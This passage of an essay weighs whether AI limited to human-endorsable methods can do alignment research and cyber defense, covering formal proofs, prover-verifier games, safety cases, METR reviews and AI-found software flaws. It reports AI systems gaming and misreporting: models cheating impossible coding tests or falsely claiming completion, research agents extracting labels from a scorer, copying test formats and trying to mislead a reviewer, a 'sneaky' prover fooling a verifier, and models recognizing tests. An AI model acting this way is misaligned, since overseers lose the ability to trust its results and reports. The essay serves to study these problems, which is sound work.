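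People can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. If the world model allows for a wide range of responses, the guarantee can cover patients the designers know little about, but the pump then has to be more cautious and may treat typical patients less well. Doctors and engineers can also read and criticize the world model and the specification, which is much better than having to trust a neural network. The approach therefore looks promising for machines with a narrow job in a setting that people understand, but much less so for an AI that advises a government, because the world model would have to predict how millions of people react.

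Progress since 2024 has helped mainly with the third part. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a program led by Dalrymple that covers all three. AI has also greatly reduced the work needed to write formal proofs. These used to take teams of experts years, partly because they are much longer than ordinary proofs. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that they are around 1,000 times as long for some results about abstract computers. In September 2026, an Anthropic model finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Buzzard, who had been working on one too, reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

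Proofs have become easier to produce, but good world models have not become easier to write. Mathematics doesn't need a world model, because a theorem about prime numbers makes no prediction about patients, markets or other AI systems. Mathematical specifications are also unusually good, since mathematicians have often spent decades agreeing on exactly what a conjecture means. In other fields, the world model and the specification are now the main obstacles.

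### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that checking a solution is not, in general, easier than finding one. Many people get the opposite impression from NP, a class of problems in computer science. But NP includes only problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, so the usual belief about NP is only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

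Wentworth gives an example where finding a solution is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

One reply is that people who ask for work don't have to accept whatever answer they get. Someone who wants a program that stops can reject every program that doesn't obviously stop, or demand a proof that it does. The AI then has to find a solution that is easy to check as well as correct. This works well for the example, but rejecting whatever is hard to check also limits the AI, and will sometimes rule out the best solution. That loss should usually be smaller than the loss from requiring endorsable methods, since the AI can still search for solutions by any method.

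The two sides also disagree about what everyday experience shows. Defenders of checking point out that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answers that reviewers and investigators are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant death. Defenders reply that almost nobody would feel competent to write one under that threat either, and that a fair chance of catching a cheat is often enough when people delegate work. Whether it is enough here depends on the stakes, since a fair chance of catching bad work is fine when a mistake wastes a week but useless when a single mistake is fatal.

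The two sides address each other's arguments most directly on computer security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, because a hole could be anywhere. But once someone points to a hole, others can usually confirm it, if necessary by breaking in. People could therefore reward one AI for finding holes in another's work. Wentworth doubts that this works for every hole, since people would rarely notice when they had failed to recognize a real one. The other side suggests looking for such cases by degrees, asking whether some flaws take an expert ten hours, or a hundred, to recognize after someone has explained them. Some entries in a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent were easy to recognize once someone pointed out the trick.

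It is easier to show that a program has a hole than to show that it has none. Finding and fixing holes one at a time never establishes that none are left. A formal proof can establish this for a precisely defined kind of hole, which is why verified software appeals to people who work on defense. But someone still has to define what the program should do. If a company hires a contractor to write part of an app, writing that definition may take as much work as writing the code, and the company may not know what it wants in enough detail to try.

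### What it costs to make results understandable

Where no formal check exists, people have to judge an AI's arguments by reading them, so the arguments need to be readable. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early OpenAI experiment that measured how much performance is lost when a model's solutions must be readable. One language model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much weaker model, the verifier, judged whether its solutions were correct.

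The researchers first trained the prover only to get the right answers. Its solutions became more accurate but harder to follow, and people with little time to check them made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from less optimized models. The researchers then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that it would accept, and they kept retraining the verifier on both. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge as training went on. They were also less accurate than those of the prover trained only to get the right answers, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

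The models are now obsolete, and the size of the tax is weak evidence about today's systems. The more lasting lesson is that the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became harder for people to catch. The same game can produce both clear arguments and skillful deception, so a developer who uses it has to know which kind of prover it has trained. The researchers could tell because they had the correct answers.

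People can also try to learn a method after an AI has discovered it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched its internal activity for patterns that affected its choice between lines of play, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only concepts that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set.

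The study had only four players, and some of their gain could have come from practice. Because the researchers discarded concepts that were hard to teach, the study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn. But it suggests that some of what looks inscrutable in a superhuman system is merely unfamiliar. Developers could let an AI find methods by trial and error, then use only those that experts have come to understand. In chess, the experts could test their understanding by playing, but in a field with no clear way to win, experts might come to believe a wrong explanation.

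### Claims without a certificate

Before releasing a model, a developer would like to know that it will stay honest in use. No one knows what a certificate for this would look like. Nobody has defined honesty precisely enough for a proof checker, and a world model would have to cover everyone who might talk to the system. The claim also applies to every situation the model will meet, so no number of honest answers can rule out the one serious lie that would refute it.

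Tests can provide some evidence that a model is honest. If it answers honestly in 3,000 randomly chosen test conversations, testers can be 95% confident that it is dishonest in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations of that kind. If the model has a million conversations a day, almost 1,000 of them could still be dishonest. This estimate also holds only if real use resembles the tests. A model that can detect tests might be honest in all of them and dishonest later, and 3,000 more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

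For claims like this one, people can rely only on what they know about how the developer trained the model and how it works internally. The third position therefore can't replace endorsable methods everywhere. Applying it to mathematics also affects other work, because developers train an AI on outcomes to get it to find proofs in ways nobody could foresee. They then have a very capable system with habits that no overseer approved, and they are strongly tempted to use it for work that nobody can check.

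## Whether alignment research can be done this way

People can check some alignment research, but can only think and argue about the rest. If an AI trains a model to be more honest, a test can show whether the model now lies less often. If the AI then argues that the test predicts how the model will behave once it has real power, nobody can check that claim without giving the model power. How much an AI can contribute to alignment research, with or without a limit on its methods, depends on how well people can judge its work.

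### Experiments and arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest research to evaluate tries to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Normal science is harder to evaluate, since biologists and physicists must decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means. But they can keep testing their answers against new data, and mathematicians can check each other's proofs. People therefore have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad in these fields. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to judge work by thinking and arguing about it. Their record there is much weaker, and many disagreements are never settled.

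Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. Much more of it resembles normal science, including the MONA experiments and tests of whether a model trained to write insecure code starts misbehaving in other ways, or whether auditors can find an objective that someone has hidden in a model. Carlsmith thinks this empirical alignment research is about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. In one way it is easier, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer. Conceptual alignment research includes describing dangers that no existing model poses, defining what an agent is, and working out an overall strategy for building superintelligence safely.

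This classification depends on how people can evaluate an idea, not how much thought it took to produce. General relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test it. An AI's strange idea for detecting deception could be just as easy to evaluate if it predicts what an experiment will show.

### Using experiments to improve judgment

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using that automation to help automate the rest. The goal is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that building one will mainly take much more of the empirical research already being done, and won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

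People can evaluate research by looking at the work itself or at the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow string theory may still trust a textbook on it because professors wrote it. Researchers have less evidence of this kind about an AI than about a colleague, so they may need to examine its work more closely.

Automated empirical researchers could improve both ways of evaluating. They could take questions with known answers and test whether people who don't know the answers can find them with various kinds of AI help. They could study models' internal workings on a far larger scale than people can. They could also run many more experiments like those OpenAI planned in 2023, such as training models on work that people can judge and watching how the models behave on harder work.

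These experiments might show that AI help doesn't extend human judgment very far. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems split the job into small questions and debated the answers in front of them. Experts should find it much easier to judge work at the level of the best human experts than work far beyond it. The experiments are also harder to run in fields like philosophy, where experts often disagree on the answers.

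Critics of the plan point out that empirical science depends on conceptual thinking, because someone has to notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing. For example, a test of honesty may really measure whether a model can recognize tests. The natural reply is that researchers can design another experiment to check for such a flaw once anyone suggests it, but this doesn't help with flaws that an AI misses.

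### What capabilities research has that alignment lacks

Carlsmith takes some comfort from developers' need to evaluate AI research of every kind. An AI that flatters its users or cheats on programming tasks is a bad capabilities researcher too, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems. But they may solve them too late to help with alignment, and a mistake in alignment may be fatal.

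A more basic objection is that capabilities research can eventually be judged by objective measures. The daily work can be as hard to evaluate as in any other science, but developers can later see whether their AI earns money, or whether the world produces more chips and electricity. Alignment research has no such measure available before the danger arrives, so people have to rely on fallible judgment. If this makes capabilities research inherently easier to automate, effort put into automating alignment research can narrow the gap between the two but not remove its cause. The main remedy would then be laws or social pressure that slow capabilities research.

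The objection gives reason to expect automated alignment research to lag behind, but it doesn't show that such research is impossible. It also suggests that a developer loses less by limiting an AI to endorsable methods in alignment than in a field like Go. There are no results to train on for the most important judgments in alignment, so unless skills carried over from other fields, a developer who dropped the limit would still depend on human approval or a substitute measure.

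### Errors that nobody intends

People would still have to approve the right things. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that people often won't, even if the AI has no hidden aims and never sabotages its work. The paper considers the plan to proceed in small steps, with each generation of AI agents helping people assess the next. People use the assessment to estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming (secretly pursuing an objective of its own), and they deploy the agent if the estimate is low enough.

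Bowkis and colleagues worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge anyway, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On a hard-to-supervise one, people make systematic errors, so asking more people doesn't help much.

A safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. One is judging how much substitute tests reveal about the real system. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models with deliberately planted faults, because they can't safely give an AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Another is combining many uncertain findings into one estimate. Deciding which lines of research deserve more effort is also a task of this kind.

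Human scientists also make systematic errors. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light waves travel through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct the error because they could keep testing ideas after accepting a wrong one. Alignment researchers may not have that chance if people release a dangerous AI based on a wrong assessment.

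### Why an AI's errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find an AI's errors harder to catch than a human researcher's.

Training an AI on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an AI's papers contain 100 statistical mistakes and 100 unjustified assumptions, and reviewers catch 90 of the mistakes but only 20 of the assumptions. Training then penalizes statistical mistakes far more often, so the AI learns to avoid them first. Its later papers contain fewer errors, but most of the remaining ones are the kind reviewers miss. Human researchers also want approval, but nobody trains them on it as intensively.

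An AI can also make mistakes that no person would. It might put a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might notice that, but models can also recognize who wrote a text from very faint clues, so a test's style could reveal its purpose too, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for that.

Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so a thousand of them may overlook the same flaw. A thousand human researchers share some biases too, but their educations and careers differ. AI also produces so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the more papers an assessment draws on, the harder it is to see which depend on the same assumption.

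The last reason is that a solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that humans cannot follow. This doesn't apply to an AI limited to methods humans can endorse, because it wouldn't use such arguments. The other four reasons still apply, and approval-based training may even make the first problem worse, because it rewards the AI when reviewers think well of its work.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence from models released earlier in 2026. When developers set impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People can easily catch most such behavior, and these figures don't compare AI-written alignment papers with human ones, so the claim that AI errors will be harder to catch is still a prediction. Research done by AIs is also easier to review in some ways. AIs can record every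 failed experiment, while human researchers rarely publish theirs, and developers who find a mistake shared by all copies of a model can correct it in every copy.

### When two safety tests are worth only one

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine their results wrongly. Suppose two safety tests each miss 10% of bad models. If the tests fail independently, together they miss only 1%. If their failures are fully correlated, they miss the same models, so together they still miss 10%.

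The difference also affects the decision about a particular model. Suppose one in five new models is bad and good models always pass. A model that passes both tests has about a 0.25% chance of being bad if the tests are independent, but about a 2.4% chance if they are fully correlated. Someone who assumes independence when the tests are fully correlated will therefore underestimate the risk almost tenfold, even though each test works as its designers claimed.

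More tests may not help. If each test misses one bad model in ten, ten independent tests would together miss only one in ten billion. But if 1% of bad models can recognize when they are being tested and behave well every time, at least 1% will pass however many tests researchers run, unless they find one that these models don't recognize.

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models acquire their character. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail together. Shared weaknesses can also appear suddenly, for instance if a new agent learns to influence its own training and several papers had assumed that it couldn't. A reviewer could be right to approve every paper and still approve a false conclusion drawn from them, so the limit to human-endorsable methods has to apply to how an AI combines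 evidence as well as to each experiment.

### Training an AI to judge better

An AI that helps with safety assessments therefore needs good judgment on tasks where human judgment is unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train such an AI.

A developer could train the AI on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, the AI could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then design a new test that reveals whether a model is being honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI will have learned to predict the results of bad tests. And without a way to judge the new test, the developer can't check whether the skill has carried over. A good theory of how models generalize would help, but nobody has one yet.

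The alternative is scalable oversight, which improves human judgment with techniques such as having AI systems debate each other or splitting a hard question into smaller ones. Some of the smaller questions still require judgment, such as how well the results of an experiment on a deliberately deceptive model apply to the next real model. Splitting helps only if people judge these questions more reliably than the original. Existing methods also assume the answers combine like steps in a deduction. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and the methods have no satisfactory way to recombine them.

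Researchers can work on these open problems using cases where someone knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts use AI to judge work that experts have already judged, or giving an AI research problems that people solved after its training data ended. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. An AI could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and be scored on how well another AI can use those studies to predict the original conclusions. Reviewers would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to find.

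Carlsmith hopes to automate this kind of empirical work first. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies showing how well AI can do research when it has a number to improve.

### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave AI agents a small version of the problem of supervising superhuman AI. A weak model, which stands in for people, labels examples, and a stronger model has to learn from these labels despite their mistakes. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with perfect labels. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

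Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a task about which chat answers people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments and shared findings and code. The researchers gave each agent only a vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

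The agents succeeded by relying on a score, without a human approving their steps. Many of them succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. In earlier trials, agents also did worse when people made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. This is some of the most direct evidence that requiring human approval in advance would make automated alignment research less effective. It isn't conclusive, because reviewers might have changed their minds about a direction that seemed unpromising if an agent had explained it to them.

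The researchers could understand the methods afterward, in far less time than inventing them would have taken. Wen and colleagues call one method alien. It favors training examples whose labels agree with those of examples the strong model represents similarly. A person can see why that might filter out wrong labels, so the method looks endorsable once explained, though nobody had to endorse it before the agents used it.

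The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction, submitting again and checking whether the score rose. A cap on submissions stopped such tricks only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. An overseer who reviewed each step would probably have asked why an agent wanted to resubmit the same predictions with one label changed. Requiring advance approval might therefore have blocked some of the cheating as well as some of the good ideas.

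The researchers disqualified the cheating they found and tried two of the best methods on new tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at programming. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They suspect their trial was too simple, but agents also tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

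Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less suited to it. It expects the bottleneck to move from generating ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. People would still do much of the less well-defined work, because someone has to decide what a score means.

### Ten failures with public tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered a wider range of problems. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program then scored the retrained model on three to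 five public tests whose questions the agents never saw.

For all ten behaviors, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers chose for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost all of a set of open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior.

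For the human comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviors, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 they had tried. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

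The methods were closer to endorsable than in April. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the results. One AI monitor checked that the code broke no rules, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. But no human judged whether a method was promising, so methods still survived based on their scores. The papers show that agents can present their proposals in a form people could judge in advance, but they don't show how many of the successful proposals people would have approved.

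Most of the methods were familiar. Of those meant to reduce flattery, 98% retrained the model on its own answers with the flattery removed, an approach from earlier research. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, though the first group could abandon the idea after giving it a fair try. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues required more novel methods. These scored as well or better on the tests, but in the open-ended conversations one did much better and the other did worse. For problems like these, an AI that works fast may lose little by keeping to methods that people recognize.

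Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent copied the format of a test into the training data, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 is among the methods the study reports. However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

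The improvements may also have come with a drawback that didn't lower the scores. All ten reported methods made the models somewhat worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers had a rule against serious loss of ability, but their tests were too small to reliably reject methods that caused drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is an early example of one AI helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the result is weaker evidence about behavior that the audit doesn't cover.

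A version of the paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result better. The agents improved behavior that people already knew how to measure. They didn't find unknown kinds of misalignment or work out whether a model that passes every test would be safe if given more power.

### Judging a whole safety case

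A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith thinks making one is partly conceptual work, even if all the evidence comes from experiments, because someone has to combine that evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such a case in eight main claims about misalignment. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behavior. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each narrower claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. Anthropic acknowledges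 that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could weaken the evidence from both earlier and current models.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they found Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that a higher risk would have been discovered. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

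Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so examining the models and data themselves might have resolved some of their uncertainty. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

More access doesn't remove all of the uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Outside readers have even more trouble judging the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks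 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same investigation, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to game the tests. Automated researchers that work to raise test scores could make the two harder to distinguish.

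If experts can't yet judge a safety case with confidence, developers also lack a reliable signal for training an AI to write one. People could still use an AI limited to endorsable methods to run the experiments, look for shared assumptions and attack a draft of the argument. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve, and later safety cases will have to depend more on the judgments that people find hardest to check.

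## Whether defense against cyberattacks and pandemics can be done this way

Defenders get clearer feedback than alignment researchers do, because a break-in that works on a test system proves the system was vulnerable. Karnofsky also included defense among his four uses for safe AI. But defenders face criminals, hostile states and misaligned AI systems, which will use any method that works.

Whether defenders can withstand an attack using only AI limited to human-endorsable methods depends on what they lack. They may lack the labor for routine work, such as reading millions of lines of old code for familiar mistakes. They may lack speed, if an attack does its damage before anyone responds. Or they may lack an insight, because none of them has thought of the kind of attack that is coming. Such an AI can do a vast amount of routine work, and it can react quickly where people have approved the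 reaction beforehand, but it can contribute only insights that it can explain.

### Finding flaws in software

Many cyberattacks exploit a flaw in a program, and a patch removes the flaw. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organizers had hidden 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 more in real software during a follow-up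 that ended in March 2026.

Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and 423 in April 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had given to only a few organizations, found 271 of the 423. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. However, no human team could have found so many so fast.

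The methods can also be familiar. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) describes how engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The engineers used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They also gave the same inputs to two programs that should behave identically and looked for differences, and they searched for variants of known flaws. Security engineers had used all three methods for years, but with the models, a fuzzing setup that would normally have taken them several weeks took less than a day.

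This is good evidence that defenders are short of labor more than insight. It is weaker evidence that an AI trained only on human approval would do as well. Developers train these models largely on outcomes, and a model may choose where to look on grounds that nobody could endorse. For this task, people don't need to endorse those grounds, because they can check the flaws directly.

Attackers can run the same searches, and they need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its defenders remove 90. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the other ten, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. If the defenders remove 99, that chance falls to 10%. Removing the last few flaws therefore reduces the risk much more than removing the same number early on.

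Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, thinks defenders can win because defects are finite and defenders can now find them all. If so, they would eventually succeed with enough ordinary work, provided that new code doesn't add flaws as fast as people remove old ones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, accepts that this may eventually happen but thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because they have similar tools and will probably find many of the same flaws before patches reach users. Rescorla also considers Mozilla's success a poor guide because Mozilla had access to Mythos before attackers did.

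### How far human review slows repair

Finding software flaws is no longer the slow part of cyber defense. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The count on November 2, 2026 was as follows.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
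| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can disclose. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the company's earlier figures, noting that almost nothing had been patched and objecting that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Some of the shortfall arises because patches take time and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also reported in May that several maintainers were severely overstretched, and that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

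Most of that time doesn't go into writing the patch. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem. AI reports now often identify a real bug but wrongly describe it as a security risk. Different people also run the same tools and report the same problem.

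An AI that uses only endorsable methods could do much of this work. It could remove duplicates, reproduce each failure, and write a patch and tests for it. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes a Google system that began doing part of this in July 2026. When Google's free fuzzing service finds a memory error in an open-source project, an AI agent called CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks in an isolated environment that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes, and still passes its other tests. During the trial phase, Google's engineers also read every patch before a maintainer sees it.

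The number of accepted patches is growing from a low base. CodeMender's makers got 72 fixes into open-source projects in its first six months (The Hacker News, 2025). Trail of Bits had 37 accepted in the first week of its work with OpenAI (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). Companies that repair their own code move faster because they don't depend on volunteers. Anthropic's business customers, for example, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. These numbers are all small compared with the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026, which passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the figure for all of 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026).

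Developers could move faster by letting AI approve its own patches, but a series of outages in November suggests why people hesitate. Within about a week, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple all had outages. According to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages at the NSA and the banks to badly implemented patches for flaws that AI had found. One executive told Forlini that whoever approves such a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

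The outages may not be connected. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said it had no indication that they were linked. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) cites an outage tracker's research chief, who saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. But if Warner's office is right, people had approved patches without enough testing, and an AI better at finding flaws would only have added to their queue of patches. Dropping the limit on how an AI searches for flaws does little to help repair them. More testing would help, and that is mostly ordinary work.

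Early signs suggest that the queue may shrink. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system, suggested in November that the worst of its flood of AI-prompted patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). We would expect this if Holley is right that defects are finite, but a few weeks of evidence from one project can't establish that claim.

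### Removing whole classes of flaws

Defenders can also make some kinds of flaw impossible. Much of the world's older software is written in C or C++, languages that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Most of the flaws with public catalog numbers on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors. The compiler for a memory-safe language such as Rust rejects most code that could make such a mistake, and the running program stops instead of overwriting memory it shouldn't touch.

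Engineers have known this for years, but rewriting large programs took too much time. Rescorla reports that Anthropic's Fable model recently helped translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in less than two weeks. DARPA has a program to automate translation from C. Among defensive methods, this is the clearest example of one that everyone endorses and that only a lack of labor held back.

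Reviewing the result is harder. Nobody can carefully read a million lines of new AI-written code in two weeks, so engineers have to trust it, and Rescorla regards the security of such rewrites as an open question. Running the old and new versions side by side will reveal many translation errors but not mistakes that both versions share, and a memory-safe language doesn't prevent logic errors. For example, Mythos found a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and that kind of flaw can occur without any misuse of memory.

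For the most critical components, defenders can ask for a machine-checked proof that a program has a particular property. In 2009, researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. seL4 had under 10,000 lines of C, but the project took about 20 person-years. Now that AI has made proofs far less work, defenders could apply them to many more components, such as the code that checks passwords or separates one customer's data from another's. They still can't do this for a whole hospital network, because nobody can write down everything it should and shouldn't do.

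### Approving rules instead of actions

Some attacks leave no time for review. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that AI agents can now turn public hints about a flaw into a working attack, which gives defenders less time to patch it. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle in response to bugs found by AI. Once an attacker is inside a network, defenders may have only seconds to respond.

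A defense system can react too fast for people to approve each action and still use only methods they endorse, because they can approve its rules in advance. A hospital might decide that if a computer starts changing thousands of files a minute, the system should disconnect it at once and call an engineer. People can see that this rule makes sense before any attack happens, and a machine can apply it in milliseconds.

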